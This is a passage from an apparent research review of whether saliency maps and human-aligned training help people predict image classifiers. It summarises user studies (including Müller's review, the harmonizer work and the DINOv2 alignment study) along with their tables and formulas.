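The comparison of human attention with faithfulness depends on how researchers record what people consider important. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues asked people and a network to classify the same small parts of 60 photographs, divided equally among scenes with a lighthouse or windmill, indoor scenes and landscapes. For each photograph, they selected the most important 5% of the area in four ways and covered the rest in black. One selection used the relevant regions people looked at, and another used the regions they drew around. The other two came from applying the saliency methods Grad-CAM and XRAI to the network. XRAI scores whole segments of an image instead of separate pixels.

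Participants saw a label for one second, then a partly covered photograph, and decided whether the two matched. In the harder version of the task, a wrong label always named a similar kind of scene. Participants in this version made errors on 7.7% of trials when the visible regions were those people had looked at, and on 7.8% when they were those people had drawn. The error rates were 12.0% for regions chosen by Grad-CAM and 14.4% for those chosen by XRAI.

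It made a large difference for the network. The table shows the results for photographs of lighthouses and windmills, the only ones the network could classify reasonably well from 5% of the area. The ratings come from another experiment, in which 32 people rated from 1 to 10 how well each visible region depicted its category.

| Source of the visible region | People's errors | People's rating | Network's top-5 accuracy |
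|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 9.4 | 35% |
| What people drew around | 4.2% | 9.7 | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.7 | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 8.6 | 50% |

The network's top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct category was among its five most probable answers. People were nearly perfect at recognizing the category from regions based on eye movements, but the network usually failed. An observer who found such a region convincing could therefore be quite wrong about the network's answer.

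The high accuracy on drawn regions is more encouraging for human-aligned training. The network did better with these regions than with those that saliency methods had identified as important to it. Human importance maps can thus contain evidence that a network can use, even if its own saliency maps do not highlight it. ClickMe players also marked regions by hand, so their maps may be closer to these drawings than to the eye movements in the study by Liu and colleagues.

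Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with regions selected by eye movements more because of their shape than their content. The two human selections overlapped considerably, but eye movements produced scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people could ignore but which may have interfered with the network's recognition. The amount of visible area also mattered. For indoor scenes, the network recognized nothing when only 5% of the photograph was visible, whichever method selected the regions, but its top-5 accuracy reached about 90% once XRAI regions covered more than 30%.

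These results come from one network and only 20 photographs of each kind. They show which regions allow the network to reach the correct category, but not which regions it relied on when it chose a wrong one. People would need to know that to foresee its errors.

### What harmonized training changes

Defenders of human-aligned training can reply that the neural harmonizer changes the model itself, whereas HAG-XAI only redraws its saliency maps. Fel and colleagues add a penalty during training that changes the network's weights, which in turn changes the map. If the map highlights the horse instead of the grass after this training, the network's output has become less sensitive to small changes in the grass and more sensitive to small changes in the horse.

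Harmonization also changed how networks responded to partly masked photographs, which answers the objection that it only improves the maps and makes the model look better than it is. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), which applies harmonization to six networks, makes the stronger claim that it aligns a network's representations with those of people. The training penalty does not guarantee this, because it applies only to the gradient.

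A gradient measures only how a network responds to slight changes in its input. A network could be insensitive to slight changes in the grass and still give a different answer if the grass disappeared. Harmonized training could therefore produce a human-like gradient map even if the network still depends partly on the background. This possibility should be taken seriously because harmonization hardly changed the attention rollout maps. Removing and adding regions, as Liu and colleagues did, would test whether a harmonized network's maps are as faithful as those of the ordinary network.

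Even a perfectly faithful map would not help people predict errors that a network makes while relying on the region they expect. The harmonizer does not control how the network uses the features in that region. For example, a harmonized network may rely on the head of a silky terrier, as a person would, and still classify the dog as a Yorkshire terrier. An accurate map would highlight the head, which would give people no reason to expect the error.

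The penalty may make errors with plausible maps more common. It compares the network's map with the human map for the correct label, whether or not the network classifies the photograph correctly. During training, the network therefore learns to rely on the expected region even for photographs it gets wrong. If it does the same with new photographs, its errors will come with maps that look right, and people will be less likely to foresee them than if the maps had highlighted an unexpected region.

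Whether this happens depends on how human-like a harmonized network's maps are when it is wrong. Fel and colleagues' alignment score doesn't show this, because it averages over photographs. The score could rise because the maps become more human-like mainly when the network is right, which would make the remaining strange maps a better warning of errors. It could also rise because the maps become equally human-like on correct and incorrect answers, and people could then no longer use them to tell which answers are wrong.

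## Whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier

Saliency maps greatly help people predict some classifiers and don't help them predict others. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* offers the clearest evidence, because it used the same procedure with three classifiers that behave very differently. Participants studied a classifier's outputs with or without maps, then predicted new outputs without any maps.

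### One procedure, three classifiers

One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves in photographs. The researchers deliberately trained it on photographs that led it to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that do not differ in leaf shape, so it had to use details such as the veins and the leaf's edge. The third was ResNet-50, which often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

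The researchers collected data from 1,150 people but analyzed only the 723 who passed a practice task, a quiz about the instructions and an attention check. The practice task tested whether people could use saliency maps to predict a classifier, so the results describe attentive people who knew how to read the maps, and ordinary users might benefit less.

Each person who saw maps saw only one of six kinds. Two were the plain gradient map and Grad-CAM. The other four work as follows:

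- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 80 copies of the photograph with random noise $\varepsilon$ added, $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\nabla_x f(x+\varepsilon)]$, which makes the map less speckled.
- Gradient × Input multiplies the size of the gradient by the pixel values.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image $x_0$ to the photograph, $(x - x_0)\int_0^1 \nabla_x f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))\,d\alpha$.
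- Occlusion covers one small square of the photograph at a time and records how far the classifier's score falls.

### How much the maps helped

The table gives average fidelity over the three tests, with Utility in brackets. Utility is the ratio of fidelity with maps to fidelity without them, summarized over the tests. Results in bold were significantly better than those of people who saw no maps.

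| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | **84.8% (1.13)** | 60.0% (1.00) |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0% (1.20)** | **85.0% (1.13)** | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | **83.4% (1.11)** | 58.7% (0.98) |
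| Grad-CAM | **82.5% (1.34)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | **74.9% (1.22)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |

Grad-CAM maps quickly helped people predict the biased classifier. After five photographs of huskies and wolves, people who had seen the maps predicted 77.6% of its outputs, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. The benefit for leaves looks much smaller, but Utility could not have exceeded about 1.33 there because people already predicted about three-quarters of the outputs without maps. By another measure, Grad-CAM eliminated about 54% of people's wrong predictions for huskies and wolves, and SmoothGrad eliminated about 40% for leaves.

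The best kind of map depended on the size of the features. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves. The researchers suggest that a gradient map breaks up a large region, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks that are hard to interpret. Grad-CAM shows such a region as one patch but is too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf. The neural harmonizer acts on the gradient, but a plain gradient map may not be the best way to show people what a harmonized model relies on.

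On foxes, no kind of map helped people predict the classifier better than they did without one. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because with 30 people per group making 21 predictions each, the margin of error for a difference in fidelity is at least 5 percentage points. But none of the six Utility scores was above 1.00, so a benefit as large as the one for huskies and wolves is very unlikely.

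The paper also suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because people who saw uninformative control maps did worse on huskies and wolves than people who saw no maps. The evidence for this is weak. The difference was only three percentage points, the paper doesn't report it as significant, and on leaves the control group did slightly better than the group without maps.

### Why the maps failed on foxes

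The researchers tested three possible explanations. One was that the fox maps were less faithful. They measured faithfulness by removing highlighted pixels, much as Liu and colleagues did, and found that the fox maps' faithfulness was not unusually low. In the two scenarios where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Two other measures of faithfulness predicted Utility no better.

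Faithfulness may still matter, because a poor measure of it would predict Utility badly even if faithful maps were more useful. The paper notes that these faithfulness scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels and favor saliency methods that use the same replacement internally.

The complexity of the saliency maps, which could make them hard to understand, did not explain why all the methods failed on foxes. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each map as a JPEG file, since simple images compress to smaller files. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but there was no clear pattern for leaves.

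The remaining explanation was that the highlighted parts of the two fox classes looked too much alike. For each kind of map, the researchers cut out the most highlighted patches in photographs of both classes and compared them using LPIPS, a neural-network-based measure that approximates people's judgments of visual similarity. Similarity scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, from 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes.

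Across the 18 combinations of map and scenario, the published scores for similarity and Utility have a correlation of about −0.75. Differences between the scenarios in the classifier, the subject and what participants already knew could have contributed to this. But the correlation is even stronger, about −0.97, among the six kinds of map for huskies and wolves. This suggests, from only six data points, that similarity matters even when the classifier and the task stay the same.

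The researchers suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. But in their results, Integrated Gradients helped people significantly on leaves despite a similarity score of 0.411, which was as high as any score on foxes. Maps seem to become less useful as similarity increases, but there is no clear cutoff.

### Where a classifier looks and what it uses there

If a map highlights a fox's ears, the classifier may be responding to their length, their width, the shape of their tips or their color. Suppose one classifier answers "kit fox" when the ears are long, and another does so when they are pale. Both could produce the same map for every photograph and still disagree about a fox with long, dark ears. Someone who had studied the maps could not tell which answer to expect.

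For huskies and wolves, knowing which part of the image mattered was almost enough to predict the classifier. Once people noticed that the map highlighted the background, they could see that it was snow in one photograph and grass in another, and check which label went with each. The leaves were harder, but when a map highlighted the veins or the edge, people at least knew which details to compare.

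Maps therefore helped most where the classifier's strategy differed from a person's. People expect a classifier of huskies and wolves to judge by the animal, and they can see from a map centered on the snow that it uses the snow instead. Most participants had no strategy of their own for leaves, so they learned one from the map. They could already guess that the head and ears mattered for foxes, so they learned little more from the map, as the theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto would predict.

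Saliency maps also can reveal a difference in strategy only if the classifier and people rely on different parts of the image. A classifier that recognizes cats by their fur texture uses a different strategy from people, who rely heavily on shape, but its maps would still highlight the cat.

If training stops human-aligned models from relying on unexpected regions, people may predict them better without saliency maps and gain less from seeing them. A human-aligned model could then have a lower Utility than an ordinary one even though people predict it more accurately, so comparisons between the two should also report fidelity.

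Fel responds to the problem with CRAFT, a method that automatically extracts the visual concepts a model uses and estimates how important each one is. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, lists an evaluation of CRAFT among those in which people did better with information about both "where" and "what". The evaluation used the bias and leaf scenarios, and explanations that combined the two kinds of information were the most helpful in both.

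### A classifier without a planted bias

In the husky scenario, one simple rule explained much of the classifier's behavior. Alqaraawi and colleagues studied a network without such a rule, trained to recognize 20 kinds of object. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Half of the participants saw saliency maps for the example photographs.

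Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one extra correct prediction per person. Showing participants the network's numerical scores for the examples did not significantly change their accuracy, and neither maps nor scores made them more confident.

People were much better at predicting the network's successes than its failures. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, although it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs. The paper's conclusion also gives two accuracy figures for the network's errors that appear to refer to participants who saw maps. If they do, the other figures in the paper imply the following rates:

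| What the network did | People without maps | People with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an animal that was there | 79% | 80% |
| Detected an animal that was not there | 45% | 49% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 30% | 44% |

On this reading, nearly all the benefit came from the network's errors, especially the animals it missed. Yang and colleagues' maps also raised specificity more than anything else. Even so, people with maps predicted fewer than half of the errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about types of outcome, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs or include any in which the network correctly detected nothing.

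The researchers also asked participants which features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as legs, tails and outlines. Among people who did not see maps, the figure was 54.6%, and they mentioned the background or color more often. The maps changed what people paid attention to but only slightly improved their predictions.

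Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons. A person who learns that the network uses a horse's legs still does not know how much the network's score for "horse" would fall if the legs were hidden, or how the network would respond to legs seen from another angle. Properties of the whole photograph, such as contrast and lighting, may also affect the output, but a map cannot assign them to particular pixels, so people who concentrate on the highlighted parts may overlook them. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little. Maps are much less useful for showing which evidence was missing than for showing which evidence supported a detection.

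### Predicting what the wrong answer will be

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people identify a classifier's wrong answers. Shen and Huang showed 150 crowd workers photographs that a classifier had mislabeled, along with the correct labels, and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given. Most prediction tasks also require people to decide whether the classifier will be wrong, but this one did not. Workers who also saw saliency maps were roughly 10% less accurate than those who did not.

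This result is surprising because participants saw the maps while guessing, which should have made it easier for a map to reveal the answer. Belief projection cannot explain the result, since everyone knew that the classifier's label was wrong. The maps may have drawn attention to one part of the photograph when the rest offered better clues to the classifier's wrong label.

Müller breaks down the results by the cause of the error. The maps lowered people's accuracy when the classifier had confused similar-looking things or had relied on something in the background that often appears with the wrong label. They made no difference when the classifier had named another object in the photograph, had used only part of the right object, or had been wrong only because the official label was wrong.

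The finding about similar-looking things fits the fox results. The finding about backgrounds is harder to reconcile with the huskies and wolves, where maps were most useful because the classifier relied on the background. But people in that experiment saw a series of photographs with the classifier's outputs, and could learn that it associated snow with "wolf". Someone who sees a single map centered on water or grass can tell that the background mattered, but not which label the classifier associates with it. So maps may reveal a background bias only if people can compare several of them.

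*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied visual question answering, in which a model gives a short answer to a question about an image. People predicted the model's successes, failures and answers better than chance. Their predictions improved when they became familiar with the model through practice, but not when they saw existing types of explanation. According to Müller, saliency maps sometimes made predictions worse.

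*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found that practice without maps also helped in one scenario, classifying leaves, where people's accuracy at predicting the classifier rose from 70.1% in the first test to 78.6% in the third. On foxes, accuracy was 58.8% in both tests, so familiarity with a classifier's outputs does not help if people cannot see a pattern in them. Practice and maps may both fail because the decisive details are hard to notice.

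Other studies of visual question answering in Müller's review had mixed results. Maps helped throughout in one study and made no difference in another. In three more, the effect depended on other factors. One of these found that maps helped people judge the model's accuracy only when its answer was wrong.

### Maps that show the effect of removing a region

An ordinary saliency map does not show whether a classifier needs a region or could manage without it. Shitole and colleagues developed structured attention graphs to provide this information. They divide a photograph into 49 patches and search for the smallest sets of patches that are enough for the classifier on their own. If $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the label $c$ for the whole photograph, such a set $N$ has to satisfy two conditions:

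$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x), \qquad \max_{n \subset N} f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(x)$$

The set of patches must preserve at least 90% of the original confidence, and no smaller part of it may do so. For about 80% of ImageNet photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. Some photographs contained several sets, each sufficient without the others. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two sets per photograph with no patch in common, although their breakdown lists only one for 79% of photographs.

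A graph starts with up to three sufficient sets. Below each one, it shows what remains after removing one patch, then another, with the classifier's confidence at each step. A branch ends once the confidence falls below 40%. If removing a patch lowers the confidence a lot, that patch mattered in that combination.

In the main experiment, 60 students saw two partly covered versions of each of ten photographs and had to pick the one the classifier scored higher. Those who used the graphs averaged 8.6 correct choices. Those who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 5.3, and those who saw maps from I-GOS, another saliency method, averaged 5.4. Guessing would average 5, so a single map barely helped with this task.

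The graphs did better partly because they closely matched the questions. They showed the classifier's confidence for many partly covered versions of the same photograph, though not for the two versions in the question. Participants could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Another 40 students used graphs that lacked either this feature or the lower levels, and both groups scored significantly lower than participants with complete graphs. Those without the clicking feature still scored significantly higher than participants with either kind of saliency map.

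The experiment therefore shows that people can use detailed information about what happens when regions disappear. It does not test whether they could apply what they learned to a new photograph, as participants had to in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. The graphs also took longer to read, but people who used them were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. People who used ordinary maps were about equally confident in both cases.

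The results also suggest that human importance maps do not show whether a classifier needs the regions they highlight. If a classifier can recognize a horse from either its head or its legs, covering the head may not change the label, even if both the model's map and the human map highlight the head. A person who assumes the head is necessary will then wrongly expect an error. The neural harmonizer compares each photograph's gradient map with a single human map, so it does not teach people which regions the model does not need.

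### When maps help across 68 user studies

Müller's review covers 68 studies from 52 publications, all of which measured how saliency maps affected people's performance on tasks with images. Forty-seven of the studies compared performance with and without maps. Maps improved performance in 55% of these, worsened it in 30% and had no effect in 70%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can find a benefit in one condition and no effect in another. They don't measure how large the effects were.

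The task made the biggest difference. Müller distinguishes between tasks about the model, such as predicting its output, and tasks about the image, such as deciding what it shows. Maps helped more often with tasks about the model, but the effect depended on what people had to work out:

| What people had to work out | Effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a bias or a bug | Mostly helpful |
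| How the model correctly distinguishes similar categories | Helpful |
| Why the model mislabels images | Not helpful, and harmful in one study |
| Which image features affect the model's output | Mixed |
| What an easy or difficult image shows | Rarely helpful |

No study in which people predicted a model's output found a consistent benefit from saliency maps. In tasks about the model, maps tended to help when the model was wrong but had no effect or did harm when it was right. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the model was right, because a map for a wrong answer directs people to the wrong evidence.

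Müller concludes that maps help people recognize that a model may be wrong if the cause of the error has a specific location. In one of the reviewed studies, maps helped people judge a faulty model more realistically when it relied on a misleading background. They did not help when its training labels were wrong, when part of the network had been reset, or when it received images unlike those it was trained on, all of which are faults with no typical place in the image.

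The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis, and Müller did not exclude any for poor methods. How the tasks are classified is also partly a matter of judgment. Some of the agreement between studies comes from closely related work. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and the evaluation of CRAFT both support the table's findings on similar categories and on errors, and both used the leaf scenario. Müller searched the literature in February 2024, and most of the models were older ResNet, VGG and Inception networks. The pattern may not hold for current vision-language models, whose behavior people can also explore by asking questions.

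The review contains mixed evidence on whether more human-like maps are more useful. In one study of visual question answering, maps helped only if people had rated them highly, and maps with low ratings made performance worse. But three studies that compared normal maps with maps of regions people consider irrelevant found little difference in performance. In one of these, well-placed maps made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

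Müller suggests that a map's quality matters only when the task depends on knowing where something is. In these studies, researchers often produced the poor maps by training a model to rely on the background, so they were comparing sensible maps with clearly misplaced ones. That difference is much larger than the one between an ordinary model's map and a harmonized model's map, which may both fall on the animal.

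## Experiments that compare human-aligned with unaligned models

The obvious test is to train two copies of a network, only one of them on human importance maps, and ask people to predict the outputs of both. A search found no forward-simulation study of any model trained on human importance maps, with the neural harmonizer or otherwise, though it may have missed one. Colin, Oliver and Serre call the idea that alignment makes vision models more interpretable "largely untested" in a 2026 conference abstract, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* Serre is also an author of the harmonizer paper.

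The closest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of alignment or other tasks. These experiments examine the internal features of a vision model trained on similarity judgments, algorithms that rank social media posts, and machine teachers that arrange the material either the same way as their students or differently.

### Locating the features of an aligned model

In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) compared three vision transformers from the same family. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images. The third was a copy of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on NIGHTS, a dataset of people's judgments about which images in a set of three are most alike. This training adjusted the distances between images in the model's representation to fit those judgments.

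To compare what the models had learned, the researchers first had to extract features that a person might recognize. DINOv2 describes each patch of an image with 768 numbers, and a single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the numbers as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

$$a \approx \sum_{k=1}^{7680} z_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{with most } z_k = 0$$

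Here $a$ is the list of 768 numbers for one patch, $d_k$ is a dictionary entry, and $z_k$ is how strongly that entry is present. Training adjusts the dictionary until a few entries are enough to reconstruct each patch's numbers. Colin and colleagues allowed 38 entries per patch in their study of six models. Because each entry is active only occasionally, it is more likely to stand for one thing, such as a wheel or a type of fur. These entries are the features that participants had to locate.

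The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. They also trained a simple classifier on top of each model, which showed how much each feature contributed to the predicted label. They then chose one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and took the three features that mattered most for its label, which gave 1,677 trials per model. Each trial had three steps:

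1. The participant saw a synthetic image that activates the feature as strongly as possible, nine photographs that also activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is.
2. The participant saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to appear.
3. The researchers compared the click with the feature's heatmap for the new photograph, which the participant had not seen.

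The score depends on how the clicked spot ranks among all the pixels in the heatmap. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the share with a value no higher than the heatmap's mean, the score is:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on the strongest point scores 1, and a click on a point of average strength scores 0.5. The researchers recruited 162 people and analyzed data from the 119 who passed the practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal time. The table gives median scores as percentages.

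| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with NIGHTS judgments | Median score for locating features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84% | 86.8% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Aligned DINOv2 | 77% | 95.5% | 86.8% |

People located the aligned model's features significantly better than those of either other model. The difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant, so the steady rise in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Colin and colleagues also suggest that the models differed most in their most important features, which would matter for predicting labels. But the statistic they cite shows only that scores varied with a feature's importance, not that the gap between the models did.

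This is the best evidence so far that training on human judgments can make part of a vision model easier to understand. However, the training used similarity judgments, and a model can agree with people about which images are alike without relying on the parts of an image that people consider important. The experiment also included only one aligned model. It had no copy of DINOv2 given the same amount of extra training on something other than human judgments, and such training might also have changed the features.

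Participants never predicted a label, and the aligned model's labels could be harder to predict because it made more errors. It was wrong on 23% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 16% for the original. People who always named the true label would therefore match the aligned model on 77% of photographs and the original on 84%. Even if they predicted none of the original's wrong labels, they would have to predict about 30% of the aligned model's wrong labels, and still predict all its correct ones, to match both models equally often.

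### Whether localization alone could explain the gain

The aligned model's features covered smaller and more consistent areas than those of the other two models. Colin and colleagues describe this as the most noticeable effect of alignment and suggest that it may also explain the loss of accuracy, since the features seem to use less of the surrounding context. More localized features could raise the scores even if people don't understand the model any better.

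A person's score can depend on a feature's size as well as on how well they understand it. Suppose a person knows which region a feature occupies and clicks at random within it. If the feature fills half of the photograph and half of the pixels are below the mean, the person will score 0.75 on average. If the feature fills a tenth of the photograph and 80% of the pixels are below the mean, the average is 0.875. The person understands both features equally well, but in this invented example the scores differ by 12.5 percentage points, not far below the 15.6-point gap between the two versions of DINOv2.

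Small features don't raise the score of someone who has no idea where to click. A random click in the photograph scores $0.75 - p_\mu/2$ on average, which is 0.50 for the large feature in the example and 0.35 for the small one. The scoring can therefore exaggerate how well people understand localized features, but people can't score high without some idea of where the features are.

Participants may be locating the model's features by habit rather than by using the explanation. Someone who always clicks on an animal's face will do well if the model's features tend to be there. ClickMe players nearly always painted animals' faces, so alignment might make such features more common. The experiment had no group that clicked without seeing an explanation, so it did not measure how much habit contributes.

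Such baselines can change a comparison between models. In an older version of the task, people saw example images and chose which of two new photographs would activate a feature more strongly. Colin and colleagues repeated it with examples that contained almost no information about the feature. Chance was 50%, but people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. ResNet-50 had looked slightly more interpretable in the original study, with 83% against the transformer's 80%, but the transformer's score was about 27 percentage points above its baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The click task prevents people from ruling out one of two photographs, but they can still click on the most conspicuous part of an object out of habit.

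Localization may also help people understand a feature. If nine heatmaps all highlight a small area around the eye, people can tell fairly easily what to look for, whereas heatmaps that cover most of a scene leave many possibilities open. If localization does help, alignment would work by making features more localized, but that might not require human judgments. DINOv3's training encourages localized features without them, and its median score was about seven points higher than DINOv2's, although that difference could be due to chance.

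The study of six models provides some evidence that localization helps people understand features. People found features easier to locate in models whose features were more localized. In a separate task, people described features in words, and Colin and colleagues measured how similar their descriptions of the same feature were. Descriptions were more similar for models whose features were easier to locate, with a correlation of 0.82 across the six models. This similarity measure does not use the click score, so the scoring alone is unlikely to explain the differences between these models.

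These findings may not apply to the aligned DINOv2, which was not among the six models. Colin and colleagues judged its localization from examples and reported no measurement. Comparing features of similar size in the aligned and original models would show whether alignment helps in any way other than by changing feature size.

### Aligned models are not the only interpretable ones

An ordinary vision transformer trained on labeled ImageNet photographs scored 86% on the same task, close to the aligned DINOv2's score. The table compares the aligned model with the six others. NIGHTS measures fine-grained similarity. Coarse-grained alignment is how often a model agrees with people about which of three objects is the odd one out, where chance is 33%.

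| Model | Median score for locating features | Fine-grained alignment | Coarse-grained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned DINOv2 | 86.8% | 95.5% | Not reported |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3% | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 79.7% | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 71.4% | 85.1% | 40.8% |
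| DINOv2 | 71% | 86.8% | 41.9% |

Across the six models without special alignment training, Colin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 (p = 0.04) between coarse-grained alignment and how well people located features. For fine-grained alignment, the correlation was −0.41, which could easily be due to chance.

The result for fine-grained alignment seems to conflict with that for the aligned DINOv2, which improved after training on fine-grained judgments. But the six models differ by only 4.3 percentage points in fine-grained alignment, too little to reveal much of a relationship. Adding just the aligned DINOv2 changes the correlation from about −0.4 to about +0.4. It is also possible that the extra training helped by improving DINOv2's coarse-grained alignment or its localization.

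These experiments compared too few models to show whether more alignment always makes a model easier to interpret. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models and found that those with high or low alignment learned new categories from a few examples better than those with medium alignment. That study measured performance rather than interpretability, so it is only a reason not to assume that interpretability rises steadily with alignment.

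As with ratings of explanations, people's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. In the study of six models, participants were most confident when they described DINOv2's features (an average of 3.68 out of 5). Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for locating features, and people's descriptions of its features agreed the least. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

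Older evidence also suggests that people can understand the dimensions of a model built from human similarity judgments. In a 2020 study by Hebart and colleagues, described by Colin and colleagues, 20 people saw images arranged along each dimension and indicated where new ones belonged. Similarities calculated from their answers correlated strongly with the model's. This task is closer to prediction than a rating is, but the study had no unaligned model for comparison. Later work on alignment has mostly assumed that models that better predict similarity judgments are also more interpretable.

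### Algorithms that apply a concept as people do

Popowski and colleagues did ask people to predict outputs, though not those of a vision model. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict an algorithm, however complex, if and only if it meets three criteria:

- It is available, meaning that the concept behind it comes easily to mind. Sorting posts by likes is available, but sorting them by the number of commas is not.
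- It is compact, meaning that people can think of it as a single concept. A formula that combines likes, views, toxicity and factual tone is not compact.
- It is aligned, meaning that people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. An algorithm that is supposed to favor caring posts but often misjudges them is not aligned.

Alignment here refers to the algorithm's decisions, regardless of the evidence it uses. A harmonized network that relies on a terrier's head but misclassifies the breed would match human importance maps without being aligned in this sense.

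The experiment had 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms, with about 50 people for each algorithm. Each participant studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X that one of the algorithms had ranked, without any description of how it worked. They then saw pairs of posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They received feedback on ten practice questions but not on the 30 test questions. One post in each pair came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth.

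Participants predicted 85% of the rankings correctly when the algorithm met all three criteria and 54% when it did not, with 50% expected by chance. The worst result for an algorithm that met all three was 79.6%, and the best for any other was 61.6%.

Unlike these averages, the regression results show what alignment adds by itself. The table gives the accuracy they imply for a typical participant, ignoring a small difference between the two recruitment platforms.

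| Other criteria met | Not aligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48% | 58% |
| Available only | 49% | 53% |
| Compact only | 53% | 58% |
| Available and compact | 58% | 89% |

Alignment had no significant effect when the algorithm met neither of the other criteria. When it met both, alignment raised the odds of a correct prediction about sixfold. This makes sense because people cannot benefit from agreeing with an algorithm about a concept if they never work out which concept it uses.

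An image classifier that names objects should easily meet the first two criteria, since people already know its task. Under the theory, alignment should then make a large difference. This supports the claim about human-aligned models if "aligned" means that a model gives the same answers as people, but it doesn't support the further assumption that training on importance maps produces such a model.

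The size of the effect probably does not carry over to classifiers either. The researchers had randomly swapped part of the ranking in several of the unaligned algorithms, and nobody can predict random swaps. A classifier's errors have causes, so people who learn that a network associates snow with wolves can predict some of its errors, even if they would not make those errors themselves. An unaligned classifier may therefore be more predictable than an algorithm with random swaps.

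Some participants also predicted the rankings well for the wrong reasons. For the algorithm that sorted by likes, sorting by replies, retweets or views would have put every pair of test posts in the same order. Of the people whose algorithm met all three criteria, 61% gave a description that closely or completely matched how it worked. Across all conditions, participants who described the algorithm completely correctly averaged 97.5% accuracy, while those who described it completely wrongly averaged 55%.

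The finding that no smaller set of criteria is enough calls for caution. Popowski and colleagues classified the algorithms themselves, and in an earlier version of the study, the combination of available and aligned also improved predictions significantly. They traced this largely to one algorithm whose rankings people could predict from unrelated features of the posts, and replaced it and two others before running the study again. The regression accounts for differences between participants but not between individual algorithms, and only five algorithms met all three criteria. Still, the worst of those five scored 18 percentage points above the best of the rest, so the main result is unlikely to be an accident of selection.

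Popowski and colleagues also say that their theory would need to be extended to cover predicting errors, because people often need to know how an algorithm works internally to detect where it fails. A person who supervises a classifier has to predict its errors.

### Learning from an aligned teacher

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, 2024) studied whether people learn more from a machine that represents the material as they do. Each of 480 participants had to sort the cells of a grid into categories. The grid had 36 blank cells in one version and 49 drawings of stick-figure dinosaurs in the other, with similar dinosaurs near each other. The categories were either the four quadrants of the grid or its columns.

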